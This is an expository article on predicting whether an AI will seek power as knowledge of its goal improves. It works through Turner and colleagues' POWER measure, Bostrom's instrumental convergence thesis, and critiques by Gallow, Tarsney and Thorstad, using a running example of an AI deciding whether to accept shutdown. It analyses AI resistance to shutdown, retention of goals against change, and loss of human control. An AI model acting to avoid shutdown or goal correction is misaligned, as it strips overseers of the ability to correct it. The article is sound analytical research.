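# How predictions of AI power-seeking change as the AI's goal becomes better known

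## Predicting power-seeking from uncertainty about an AI's goal

In AI safety research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to influence the world. Examples include staying in operation, acquiring money or computing hardware, and stopping people from changing the system's goals. The concern is mostly with AI agents, which are, roughly, systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. Many researchers expect sufficiently capable agents to seek power, and some fear that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. The best-known argument for this expectation starts with an observer who does not know the AI's goal, and it does not assume that the AI likes power or was built to like it.

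### Means that serve many goals

The standard form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals as means to them. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

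An agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to make sure it survives, because in many scenarios it could later do something that makes success more likely. This reason applies even if the agent puts no value on its own survival, and it applies whether the agent wants to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi. Much the same reasoning applies to resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI that wants to prove mathematical theorems, which could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs.

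Bostrom's paper makes little use of the word "power", as Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Later writers used it as a common name for most of the items on Bostrom's list, since survival, resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's ability to get what it wants.

The thesis applies to a wide range of goals, but not to all of them. As Bales and colleagues observe, an AI whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery. Because of such exceptions, we can at best use the thesis to estimate how likely a particular AI is to seek power.

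A probabilistic prediction is still useful when an AI's goal is unknown. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. If its designers can reliably give it the goal they choose, an observer who knows that goal can predict that the agent will pursue it. If engineers make the agent by copying a human mind, it may inherit the human's motives. If the observer has neither kind of knowledge, they can still predict that the agent will use means that serve most goals. Bostrom needs this third way because he also holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). If so, an observer who learns that an AI is very intelligent learns almost nothing about what it wants. But the third kind of prediction is more reliable for a more intelligent agent, because it is more likely to notice which means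 would serve its goal.

The thesis infers that an agent will probably pursue what would be useful to it, but critics have pointed out that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's ends, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, which are reasons not to rob one. Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues power need not go as far as disempowering humanity. The claim that it would is much stronger and needs its own argument.

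A forecast of an agent's behaviour has to predict what the agent will pursue given the drawbacks of doing so, so it must be about a specific decision. Gallow openly accepts this. He sees a natural way to assign probabilities to the desires an AI might have, but not to the decisions it might face, so he specifies the decision and leaves the desires open.

### Credences, goals and plans

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a speaker strongly believes that she is alive, is fairly confident of living until her next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. To put numbers on a forecast of power-seeking, an observer who does not know an AI's goal can write credences as probabilities and divide a total of 1 among the goals the AI might have.

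Two mathematical representations of an AI's goal are common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. The agent collects that number at each time step it spends in the state. The environment is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states and actions in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Tarsney uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each final outcome of a decision tree. Either function can assign high numbers to any of the states or outcomes.

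A plan, or policy, lays down an action for every state in which the agent might find itself. To compare plans, one adds up the rewards each would bring, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. If a plan brings rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its value is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. A high discount rate in this sense means the agent is patient, though the name can suggest the opposite. When chance is involved, the value is the average over the possible sequences of events. The optimal value of a state for a given goal is the highest value that any plan can achieve from that state, and a plan that achieves it is optimal for that goal.

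Treating a reward function as the AI's goal is a contested idealisation. In reinforcement learning, the training method from which the term comes, reward is a signal that changes the system during training, and the finished system need not value it. In May 2023 Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorems, added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the same work. He stood by the post's narrow technical claims but judged it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because of its unrealistic picture of reward. The theorems still apply if the reward function describes what the trained AI actually values. But they also assume that the AI finds the best plan, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

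### The observer's uncertainty

Turner and colleagues do their calculations with a probability distribution over reward functions. They say this distribution can represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". For example, someone may be about to deploy a system in a familiar environment without knowing the exact form of its reward, or may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet.

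The optimality probability of an action is the probability that the action is part of some optimal plan for a goal drawn from the distribution. If the distribution expresses an observer's credences about the AI's goal, the optimality probability is her credence that the action is best for the AI's actual goal. If the AI always does what is best for its goal, and no actions tie for best, the optimality probability is also her credence that the AI will take that action.

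Tarsney sets the credences of an observer who knows nothing about the AI's goal by asking how a "random agent" would choose. A random agent's utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions, each meant to express ignorance.

- The distribution is symmetric. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives a goal exactly as likely as the original, so no outcome is a favourite in advance.
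- It is regular: every region of the space of possible goals, however small, has some probability, so that nothing is ruled out beforehand.
- Goals that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, on the ground that a system with such a goal has nothing to pursue and hardly counts as an agent.

Tarsney deliberately stops there because ignorance alone does not seem to justify further assumptions. Gallow's distribution also represents the observer's view of an imaginary superintelligence, but he assumes more, including that learning how much the AI values one possible world gives the observer no information about how much it values another. Ignorance of the AI's goal does not imply this, because an observer might well be ignorant of the goal and still expect the AI to value similar worlds similarly.

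### An AI that may accept shutdown

In a small example that combines these ideas, an AI is asked to shut down. If it accepts, it enters state S and stays there. If it stays on, it can no longer reach S, but it can settle permanently in any one of three other end states, A, B or C. Such models standardly treat shutdown as a state with no exit. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other endings.

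The observer knows all this about the situation, but she knows only that the AI's goal is one of four. Each possible goal values one end state at 1 and everything else at 0, and is labeled with the same letter as that end state. An AI with goal S does best to accept shutdown. An AI with goal A does best to stay on and go to A, and likewise for B and C. Delay doesn't change which choice is best as long as the discount rate is above 0, because the AI values nothing along the way.

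If the observer finds the four goals equally likely, she gives each a credence of 1/4. Three of them make staying on the best choice, and her forecast that the AI will stay on is

1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

None of the four goals includes staying on. The forecast is high only because the AI can reach more of the end states it might want by staying on than by shutting down.

The figure of 3/4 assumes that the AI knows which end state it wants and the observer does not. Thorstad, restating the model of Turner and colleagues, instead writes of the agent's credences about reward. If the AI were as unsure as the observer and had no prospect of finding out, each end state would have one chance in four of being the right one, and the AI would have no reason to prefer staying on.

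Equal credences over these four goals satisfy Tarsney's symmetry condition, since swapping the values of two end states either turns one candidate goal into another or leaves it unchanged. They fail his second condition because they exclude every goal that gives some value to two end states at once. The example leaves those goals out to keep the arithmetic short. A more serious problem is that the forecast depends on how the modeller divides up the end states. Suppose the modeller splits shutdown into three end states, one for each thing the operators might do with the AI's memory, and gives equal credence to the six resulting goals. The forecast falls to 1/2, though nothing about the AI has changed. Thorstad bases one of his objections to the theorems on this kind of sensitivity.

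### When the observer learns more

Almost everyone who has to make such a forecast knows more about the AI's goal than this observer does. Turner and colleagues say that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They add that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that one that avoids the problem may be hard to find. Gallow samples the AI's desires at random for the sake of argument, but concedes that a system trained for some task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any other particular thing.

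Bales and colleagues see this as a weakness on both sides of the debate. Safety depends on whether power is useful for the goals that future systems will actually have, and those may be quite unlike a typical possible goal. A theorem about most goals could therefore be true but not apply to them. Similarly, Gallow reports that randomly chosen desires do not favour several of the means on Bostrom's list, but that result might not hold for the systems that people build.

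Suppose the observer of the shutdown choice keeps learning about the AI until she has a point credence (a credence of 1 in a single goal). How does her probability of 3/4 change along the way, and which discoveries would raise it rather than lower it? Could she have made a prediction at the start that no later discovery about the goal would overturn?

Turner and colleagues define "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging optimal value over a distribution of goals. Tarsney notes that in ordinary use the word can also mean the ability to bring about what one desires, which depends on what those desires are. An observer who doesn't know the AI's goal can use only the first meaning. Once she knows the goal, she can use either, and they can give different answers. Suppose the AI turns out to have goal S. Staying on still leads to three end states and shutdown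 to only one, but that one is the only one that satisfies S. By accepting shutdown, the AI gives up power in the first sense and uses it in the second.

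## Computing a forecast when the goal is unknown

The shutdown forecast of 3/4 depends on four choices the observer made before calculating it. She listed the AI's actions and the states each could lead to, picked a set of goals the AI might have, divided her credence among those goals, and decided to compute the credence that staying on is best. A forecast for a realistic system takes the same steps with far more states and goals, and a different choice at any step can change the forecast.

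The list of options depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose the AI enters a state called On when it refuses to shut down, and moves from there to A, B or C. Suppose also that its goal may value any of these states, including On, and that the observer has no reason to expect it to value one more than another. If the discount rate is close to 0, the AI cares only about its next state. It compares On with S, so the observer should give staying on a probability of 1/2. If the discount rate is close to 1, the one step spent in On hardly matters. The AI compares S with the best of A, B and C, so the probability rises to 3/4.

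Instead of the four goals in the running example, Turner and colleagues often use a much wider set, in which each state's reward is a separate random draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. This is the maximum-entropy distribution for rewards in that range, which roughly means that using it requires as few assumptions as possible. The forecast for a patient AI is the same, because each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward and the AI can reach three of them only by staying on.

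### Optimality probability, average optimal value and POWER

In symbols, with D for the observer's distribution over goals, the optimality probability of action a in state s is

P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a goal R drawn from D has at least one optimal plan that takes action a in state s.

The words "at least one" matter when actions tie. Under a goal that gives equal reward to all four end states, accepting and refusing shutdown are both optimal. Such a goal counts towards both probabilities, so they add up to more than 1. With independent uniform rewards, ties have probability zero.

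To measure power, Turner and colleagues start from average optimal value, the average over D of the optimal value V*(s, γ). They find the best plan for each goal separately and then average the values of those plans, so a state scores well if it offers a good plan for each of many goals, even if those plans have nothing in common.

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about, and it usually grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. The measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER corrects both:

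POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, leaving γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + ⋯. If each of these rewards were 1, the sum would be γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for a discount rate of 1/2 and 99 for 0.99. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns both sums into 1. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per future step, with nearer steps weighted more heavily, and it stays on the same scale whatever the discount rate.

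Turner and colleagues work out three cases with independent uniform rewards. At a dead end the agent receives the same reward for ever, and since a draw between 0 and 1 is 1/2 on average, POWER is 1/2. In another state the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It gets the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below a number x is x², from which it follows that the larger is 2/3 on average, and POWER is 2/3. (For n lasting options the figure is n/(n + 1).)

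In the remaining case, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. If the neighbouring state has a higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is almost 2/3 for a very impatient agent and falls towards 7/12 for a very patient one. So POWER also depends on how long the agent can stay in the states it reaches.

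In the shutdown example, independent uniform rewards give S a POWER of 1/2 and On a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. The optimality probability of staying on is also 3/4 for a patient AI, but the two figures would differ under most other distributions. They match here because, with uniform rewards, if the best of A, B and C has reward m, the chance that S has a lower reward is also m. The average of m is therefore both the POWER of On and the probability that staying on is optimal.

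An observer could also try to measure power without referring to any goals. Empowerment is an older measure from information theory. In a simple deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach after a given number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps. They also describe two environments in which the agent can reach the same number of states at each step, but it can choose its earlier and later states independently in only one of them. Empowerment is the same in both, but POWER is higher where the choices are independent.

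### When the action with more POWER is less likely to be best

An action that leads to less POWER can be more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which the rewards are again independent and uniform and the agent is very patient. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and northeast with probability 2/3.

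An environment with these four figures is easy to construct. Going north takes the agent to a state X, where it can stay forever or move on to a junction. Going northeast takes it directly to the junction, from which it can settle in P or Q but cannot return to X. Going north keeps X, P and Q within reach, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4. Going northeast leaves only P and Q, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. But for two-thirds of goals, the best of the three states is P or Q, so seeking POWER by going through X only delays the agent.

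The two measures give different results because the possible mistakes differ in size. An agent that goes through X on its way to P loses one step of P's reward. An agent that heads for the junction when X is the best state loses X for good. The permanent loss is rarer but far larger. POWER is an average, so it reflects the size of each loss, while optimality probability measures only how often each action is best. Turner and colleagues compare this difference to the one between a mean and a median.

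Differences in scale between goals cause a more awkward problem. With equal credence in the four goals of the shutdown example, S has a POWER of 1/4, because it has value under only one goal, and On has a POWER of 3/4. Now suppose that goal S assigns state S a value of 10 instead of 1, while the other goals stay the same.

| Value that goal S gives to state S | POWER of S | POWER of On | Chance that staying on is best |
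|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3/4 |

By this measure, accepting shutdown has become the POWER-seeking action. The forecast has not changed, because goal S still favours shutdown and the other three goals still favour staying on.

Multiplying every reward in a goal by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, doesn't change how the AI ranks its plans, so it behaves exactly as before. Gallow uses this fact in one of his proofs, where he shifts the scale of the AI's desires so that their expected strength is zero. An AI that values only S, at 10, is the same AI as one that values only S, at 1, described in different units. But an average over goals depends on how the units of one goal compare with those of another, and the AI's behaviour can't reveal how they compare.

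An observer who wants to use POWER therefore needs a reason for her choice of scale. She could set the best state for each goal at 1 and the worst at 0, which would reproduce the figures in the first row of the table. She could instead make the rewards in each goal add up to 1, but then a goal that values A and B equally would contribute only half as much at its best state as a goal that values A alone. Both rules treat the states alike, and it is hard to see what would make one of them correct. A scale is easier to defend when it measures something the observer already cares about, such as money earned for the AI's owner. If she only wants to predict a choice, she can avoid the problem by computing optimality probability.

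Optimality probability and POWER both still assume that the AI finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues think it would be wrong to say that a person has the power to win the lottery just because some plan would pick the winning ticket. They therefore define a version of POWER that replaces the best plan for each goal with the best plan the agent knows about. In their example, the agent can go left to a place with two end states or right to a place with three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one particular action, out of far too many to search. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably find both end states on the left and only one on the right, so going left gives it more usable power even though the right has more end states.

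The same agent gains power as it learns. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 if it ever learns to reach all five. When forecasting, the observer should therefore list the options the AI is likely to find, which may be a small part of those that exist.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

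Gallow asks what an observer can predict about any decision an AI faces. He treats the AI's desires about different possible worlds (complete ways for things to turn out) as independent. He also assumes that the observer expects each world to satisfy those desires equally well, and that she thinks a world is as likely to exceed this expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.

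Gallow proves that randomly chosen desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts, because any desires that favour one act by some margin have equally likely mirror-image desires that favour the other by the same margin. With three or more acts, the chances can be unequal, and he finds three biases. He counts an AI as biased towards an act if it is more likely to choose that act than it would be if all the available acts were equally likely, so the chance may still be well under 1/2.

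The AI is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. It judges an act by averaging its desires over the worlds the act might bring about, weighted by how likely each is. An average of several random numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single random number. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of the observer's distribution for an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act that could equally well lead to either of two worlds. A wider spread makes an act more likely to come out either best or worst. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts with different spreads have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of coming out best, so the effect can be modest. He also shows that when every act leads to its own distinct worlds, each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹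 chance of coming out best, which is 25% for three acts.

An AI is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose it can choose between a and b with its present desires, or can first adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The AI may care whether its desires change, so getting a with new desires is a different world from getting a with the old ones. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it only the third. If the observer has the same expectations about how much the AI values each world, the chance that it does better by keeping its desires is 2/3.

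The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a series of prizes offered one per day, where taking a prize ends the game. An AI that declines the first prize can still get whichever of the others it likes best, so it is very likely to wait if its desires are chosen randomly and the series is long. The shutdown example has the same structure, with S as the first prize and A, B and C as the later ones.

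Gallow finds no general bias towards the means on Bostrom's list, except for keeping one's desires. Improving its reasoning may even leave more to chance, because the AI cannot tell beforehand what it would choose afterwards. He also argues that a bias towards having later choices is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose an AI can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, randomly chosen desires make it more likely to play, because playing is the only way to have further choices.

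Gallow's result about pairs of acts also holds for contingency plans, which say what the AI will do in every situation it may reach, provided that the AI settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it. This is consistent with the forecast of 3/4. In the shutdown example, the AI can plan to accept shutdown, or to stay on and go to A, to B or to C. If its desires are chosen at random, it is as likely to prefer accepting shutdown to going to A as the other way round, and the same is true of every other pair of plans. Three of the four plans begin with staying on, so if each plan has a 1/4 chance of being best, the AI will stay on with probability 3/4. Some critics of the paper have made the same point about technology, arguing that each of any two long plans may be equally likely to be the better one even though nearly all the best plans begin with improving one's tools.

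The same critics suggested a model with actions more like those on Bostrom's list. A thousand numbers describe the state of the world, and the AI can make small changes to them over a million time steps. It can also spend time improving its technology, which lets it make larger changes later. Its goal is a random function of how the numbers change over time, smooth enough that similar histories have similar values. The critics expected that, for most such goals, the AI would do best to improve its technology early.

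Gallow's results do not settle whether the AI would improve its technology, because two of his biases may conflict: more plans may begin with improving technology, but such plans may also leave more to chance. Both effects disappear if the world is deterministic and the AI has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. Actions taken with better technology would still reach further. This would plausibly favour improvement for most smooth goals, but the argument rests on intuition rather than calculation.

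### Goals about states and goals about histories

Results of this kind depend heavily on which differences between outcomes can matter to the AI's goal. Suppose an AI spends its first day either earning money or idling, and on the second day presses a left or a right button. If it has money, left buys P and right buys Q. If it has none, neither button does anything and the AI ends in state R. If its goal depends only on the final state, and P, Q and R are equally likely to be best, then earning money is the best start with probability 2/3. Now suppose its goal depends on the whole history, so that idling and pressing left is a different outcome from idling and pressing right. There are four possible histories, and two of them begin with earning money. If each is equally likely to be best, the probability falls to 1/2, even though earning money still lets the AI reach more final states than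 idling does.

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, whereas Gallow lets the AI's desires range over worlds that include its own choices. His reason is that an AI that most wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to turn humanity into raw material. A model in which the AI cannot care how it spends its time would rule out that preference.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that most goals give an AI reason to seek power when goals can be about entire histories. Any behaviour, even choosing every move by tossing a coin, is best for some such goal, for example one that assigns a value of 1 to the history the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. Most of these goals amount to enormous lists of arbitrary preferences, and an AI pursuing one would have no particular reason to gather resources.

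Defenders of the argument can accept this and still think that reward functions over states are the better model. A state earns the same reward on every visit, and the rewards add up. An agent that has found a way to earn reward can often do so again, which gives it a reason to stay in operation. Defenders also argue that simple goals may be more likely than complicated ones, and may often make power useful even when they concern histories. This view seems reasonable, but an observer who adopts it is no longer reasoning from ignorance alone, because she assumes that an AI's goal will probably be simple or will probably concern states that can recur.

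The doubters also object to reasoning from optimal plans. They argue that the optimal plan in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that training might produce a network that follows rules about how to act without aiming at any outcome. The defenders answer that an AI can avoid shutdown without finding the best plan, as long as it notices that some plan does better than being shut down. That answer works for a system that compares outcomes and plans for them, so the disagreement is partly about whether training produces such systems.

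### Dividing shutdown into many states

The forecast for the shutdown example already fell when the modeller divided S into three end states. Thorstad goes further and replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that stand for harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. The AI can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do elsewhere, and the reasoning behind the forecast of resistance to shutdown now implies that the AI will tend to enter Dreamland.

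The running example shows the reversal with only nine dream states. If the AI chooses between Dreamland and staying on, and is equally likely to have any of twelve goals, each rewarding a different state among the nine dream states and A, B and C, the probability that it stays on is 3/12, or 1/4. If rewards are independent and uniform, and the AI can remain in whichever dream state it likes, the POWER of Dreamland is 9/10 and the POWER of On is 3/4.

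Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two poor options. They can accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, but then engineers can easily remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland and letting them enter it. Or they can say that a sophisticated AI would see that the dream states are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument. If an AI would treat a thousand dream states much as it treats one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

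One can defend the mathematics against this objection, because the forecast of 1/4 is correct for the credences behind it, although those credences are implausible. If an AI really were as likely to care most about one particular way of counting sheep as about any outcome in the outside world, a large Dreamland would attract it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their way of counting weights every reassignment of the rewards equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

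An observer can put the more plausible view into her calculation. Let p be her credence that the AI distinguishes between the nine dream states in the way the twelve goals do. If it doesn't, she treats Dreamland as one end state and returns to the four original goals. Her forecast that the AI stays on is then

p × 1/4 + (1 − p) × 3/4 = 3/4 − p/2.

If p is 1/10, the forecast is 0.70, so dividing up the dead end has made little difference. The forecast falls below 1/2 only if she thinks the AI is more likely than not to care which sheep-counting state it is in.

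But the same question arises about A, B and C. If they stand for three ways of running the same factory, the AI may not distinguish between them either, and treating them as one end state would lower the original forecast from 3/4 to 1/2. To keep the higher figure, the observer needs a reason to think that the outcomes open to a running AI differ in ways that matter to its goal, and that the outcomes of shutdown do not. She may well have one, since people usually train AI systems to affect things outside themselves. That reason depends on knowing something about how people build AIs, and Thorstad argues that predictions of power-seeking need substantive assumptions of this sort.

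## Updating the forecast as credence narrows to one goal

An observer's credences about an AI's goal depend partly on what she knows about how people build AIs. As those credences change, so do her forecast and the POWER she calculates for each state. Once she puts all her credence on one goal, a state's POWER is its value for that goal rather than an average over many goals, and POWER can be highest at a dead end.

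### The two parts of POWER

Suppose the AI in the shutdown example has stayed on, and the observer has to write a plan for it. She gives each of the four goals a credence of 1/4. Whether she sends the AI to A, B or C, her plan is right for one goal in four, so it earns 0.25 per step on average. If she learned the goal first, she would fail only for goal S, which the AI can no longer achieve, and her plans would earn 0.75 per step on average. Knowing the goal therefore raises her average by 0.5 per step.

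In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls this difference the value of reward information. He defines it as average optimal value minus the optimal value of the averaged goal. The averaged goal gives each state its average reward under the observer's credences. In this example, that average is 0.25 for each end state.

The value of a fixed plan is a discounted sum of rewards, so the observer gets the same number whether she averages the plan's value over the goals or calculates its value under the averaged goal. The best plan for the averaged goal is therefore the single plan that does best on average when she doesn't know the goal.

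Let V(π, R) be the value of plan π under goal R, starting from some given state. Without knowing the goal, the most she can achieve on average is

max over π of [average over R of V(π, R)].

If she learns the goal before choosing, it is

average over R of [max over π of V(π, R)].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. For each goal, the plan chosen for that goal does at least as well as a plan chosen for all of them, and what is true for each goal is also true on average. This is how Turner proves that the value of reward information is never negative. In mathematical terms, optimal value is a convex function of the goal. (A corollary in the thesis calls it concave, but the lemma behind it implies convexity.)

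Turner's definition of the value of reward information leaves out the factor (1 − γ)/γ that POWER includes, so we have to put it in before adding the two parts. With R̄ for the averaged goal and V* for optimal value, they are

best single plan = (1 − γ)/γ × [V*(R̄) − R̄(s)]

value of reward information = (1 − γ)/γ × [average over R of V*(R) − V*(R̄)].

When we add them, V*(R̄) cancels and the sum is POWER.

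The two parts can also be separated in time. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistant that learns its true goal only at some later step. It proves that the assistant's expected return is the reward it earns on the averaged goal until that step, plus the discounted POWER of the state in which it learns the goal. The AI in the shutdown example knows its goal from the start, so information about the goal is valuable only to the observer writing the AI's plan.

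At a point credence, the averaged goal is simply the known goal R. Choosing a plan with the goal known is then the same task as choosing one for the averaged goal, so the value of reward information is zero. What remains is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × [V*(R) − R(s)],

which is the known goal's own optimal value, normalised in the usual way. Thorstad starts from this case when he introduces the measure, taking a state's power under known rewards to be roughly the value of the best policy from it.

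The value of reward information is zero whenever one plan is optimal for every goal the observer still thinks possible, even if she isn't certain which goal the AI has. At a dead end, for example, the AI has only one thing to do, so learning its goal can't improve the plan. Turner leaves open the question of when in general the value is small, but high credence in one goal is sufficient if rewards are bounded. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the observer has a credence of 0.95 in one goal. If she uses the best plan for that goal, she loses at most 1 per step, and only in the 5% of cases where she is wrong. The normalised value is therefore at most 0.05, and it shrinks towards zero as she becomes more certain.

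### From equal credences to certainty

The table gives the two parts of POWER for the state On, which the AI enters by refusing to shut down. The last column gives the POWER of the shutdown state S for comparison.

| Observer's credences | Best single plan from On | Value of reward information | POWER of On | POWER of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each goal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on A, 0.1 on each other goal | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
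| 1 on A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 on S, 0.1 on each other goal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 on S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the observer has a credence of 0.7 in goal A, her best single plan is to send the AI to A. If she learned that the goal was B or C, which together have a credence of 0.2, she could change the plan. Learning that the goal was S would not help, because no plan that starts from On can reach S.

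The value of reward information is also 0.2 when her credence in S is 0.7, but POWER is then only 0.3. She therefore cannot judge whether the AI is likely to stay on from how much she would gain by learning its goal.

In this example, the POWER of On equals the probability she gives to the AI staying on, because the AI can earn exactly 1 per step from On under every goal that favours staying on, and nothing there under goal S. If p is her credence in goal S, both the POWER of On and her forecast are 1 − p, and the POWER of S is p. On therefore has more POWER than S until p passes 1/2, at which point the POWER-seeking action changes from staying on to accepting shutdown.

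When S is certain, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1, the maximum for any state when rewards are capped at 1. Turner and colleagues note that, in their main example, a dead end likewise has maximal POWER if the distribution over goals puts all its probability on the agent valuing only that dead end. They also note that optimality probabilities can go to 0 and 1 in the same way, so what optimal policies "tend" to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs.

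The forecast and the ranking by POWER flip at the same value of p only because the four goals use the same scale. If goal S again values its end state at 10, the POWER of S is 10p, which exceeds the POWER of On once p passes 1/11. At that threshold, the forecast probability that the AI will stay on is still above 0.9. Once all credence is on one goal, the choice of scale can no longer change which state has the most POWER.

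### Narrowing can move the forecast either way

As an observer learns more about an AI's goal, her forecast that it will stay on can become more or less certain. If she rules out S and keeps A, B and C equally likely, the forecast rises from 3/4 to 1, although she still has no idea which of the three goals the AI has. If she instead rules out B and C, the forecast falls to 1/2, so she is less sure what the AI will do even though she has ruled out more goals. Once she knows the goal, the forecast is 0 if the goal is S and 1 if it is any of the others.

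The forecast can also stay the same even when she learns a lot about the goal. Suppose she learns that the AI's training could have produced goal A or goal S, but not B or C, and that A is three times as likely as S. Her credence is now 3/4 in A and 1/4 in S, and her forecast is still 3/4. The POWER of On is also still 0.75, but all of it now comes from the best single plan, because she would send the AI to A whether or not she knew the goal.

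The forecast depends only on the total credence on each side of the decision, so the forecaster can update it using odds. She starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the AI's goal favours staying on. She then multiplies them by the probability of the new evidence if the goal favours staying on, divided by its probability if the goal favours shutdown. For example, she may read in the training records that the developers often rewarded the AI for stopping when asked. If she thinks such a record is three times as likely for an AI with goal S, the only goal that favours shutdown, as for one with any of the other goals, the odds become 1 to 1 and the forecast becomes 1/2. If she thinks the record is equally likely either way, the forecast stays at 3/4.

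A run of discoveries may move the forecast down and then sharply up. Suppose a forecaster starts with four equally likely goals, A, B, C and S, and only S would not lead the AI to seek power. She might rule out C, then B, and finally S, which would move her forecast from 3/4 to 2/3, then to 1/2, and then to 1. The first two falls gave her no reason to expect a third, because A and S were still equally likely.

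### Why the expected forecast stays the same

Although any particular discovery can move the forecast, its average over the possible discoveries is already known. To see why, take a finite list of goals and let c(R) be the observer's credence in goal R. Let x(R) be 1 if staying on is best for R and 0 if it is not. The forecast is then

sum over R of c(R) × x(R).

POWER has the same form, except that x(R) is the normalised optimal value of R. In both cases x(R) depends on the goal and the environment but not on anyone's credences, so both quantities are linear in credence. This means that mixing two sets of credences mixes the results in the same proportions. Turner proves this for any two bounded distributions over reward functions. (The heading of his proposition uses the word "convex", but he proves an equality.) An observer who gives equal credence to two accounts of how training works,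 one implying a forecast of 0.9 and the other 0.3, should forecast 0.6.

Now suppose she is about to see some evidence e, which could come out in various ways. After seeing it, her credence in R will be P(R given e). Averaged over the possible results, her new forecast is

sum over e of P(e) × [sum over R of P(R given e) × x(R)].

P(e) × P(R given e) is the probability of both R and e, so summing it over every possible result e gives c(R), and the expression becomes her original forecast. The same proof works for POWER.

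Suppose a test can show her whether the goal is in the pair S and A or the pair B and C, and she thinks the two results are equally likely. The first would move her forecast to 1/2 and the second to 1, for an average of 3/4.

| | Chance | Best single plan from On | Value of reward information | POWER of On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
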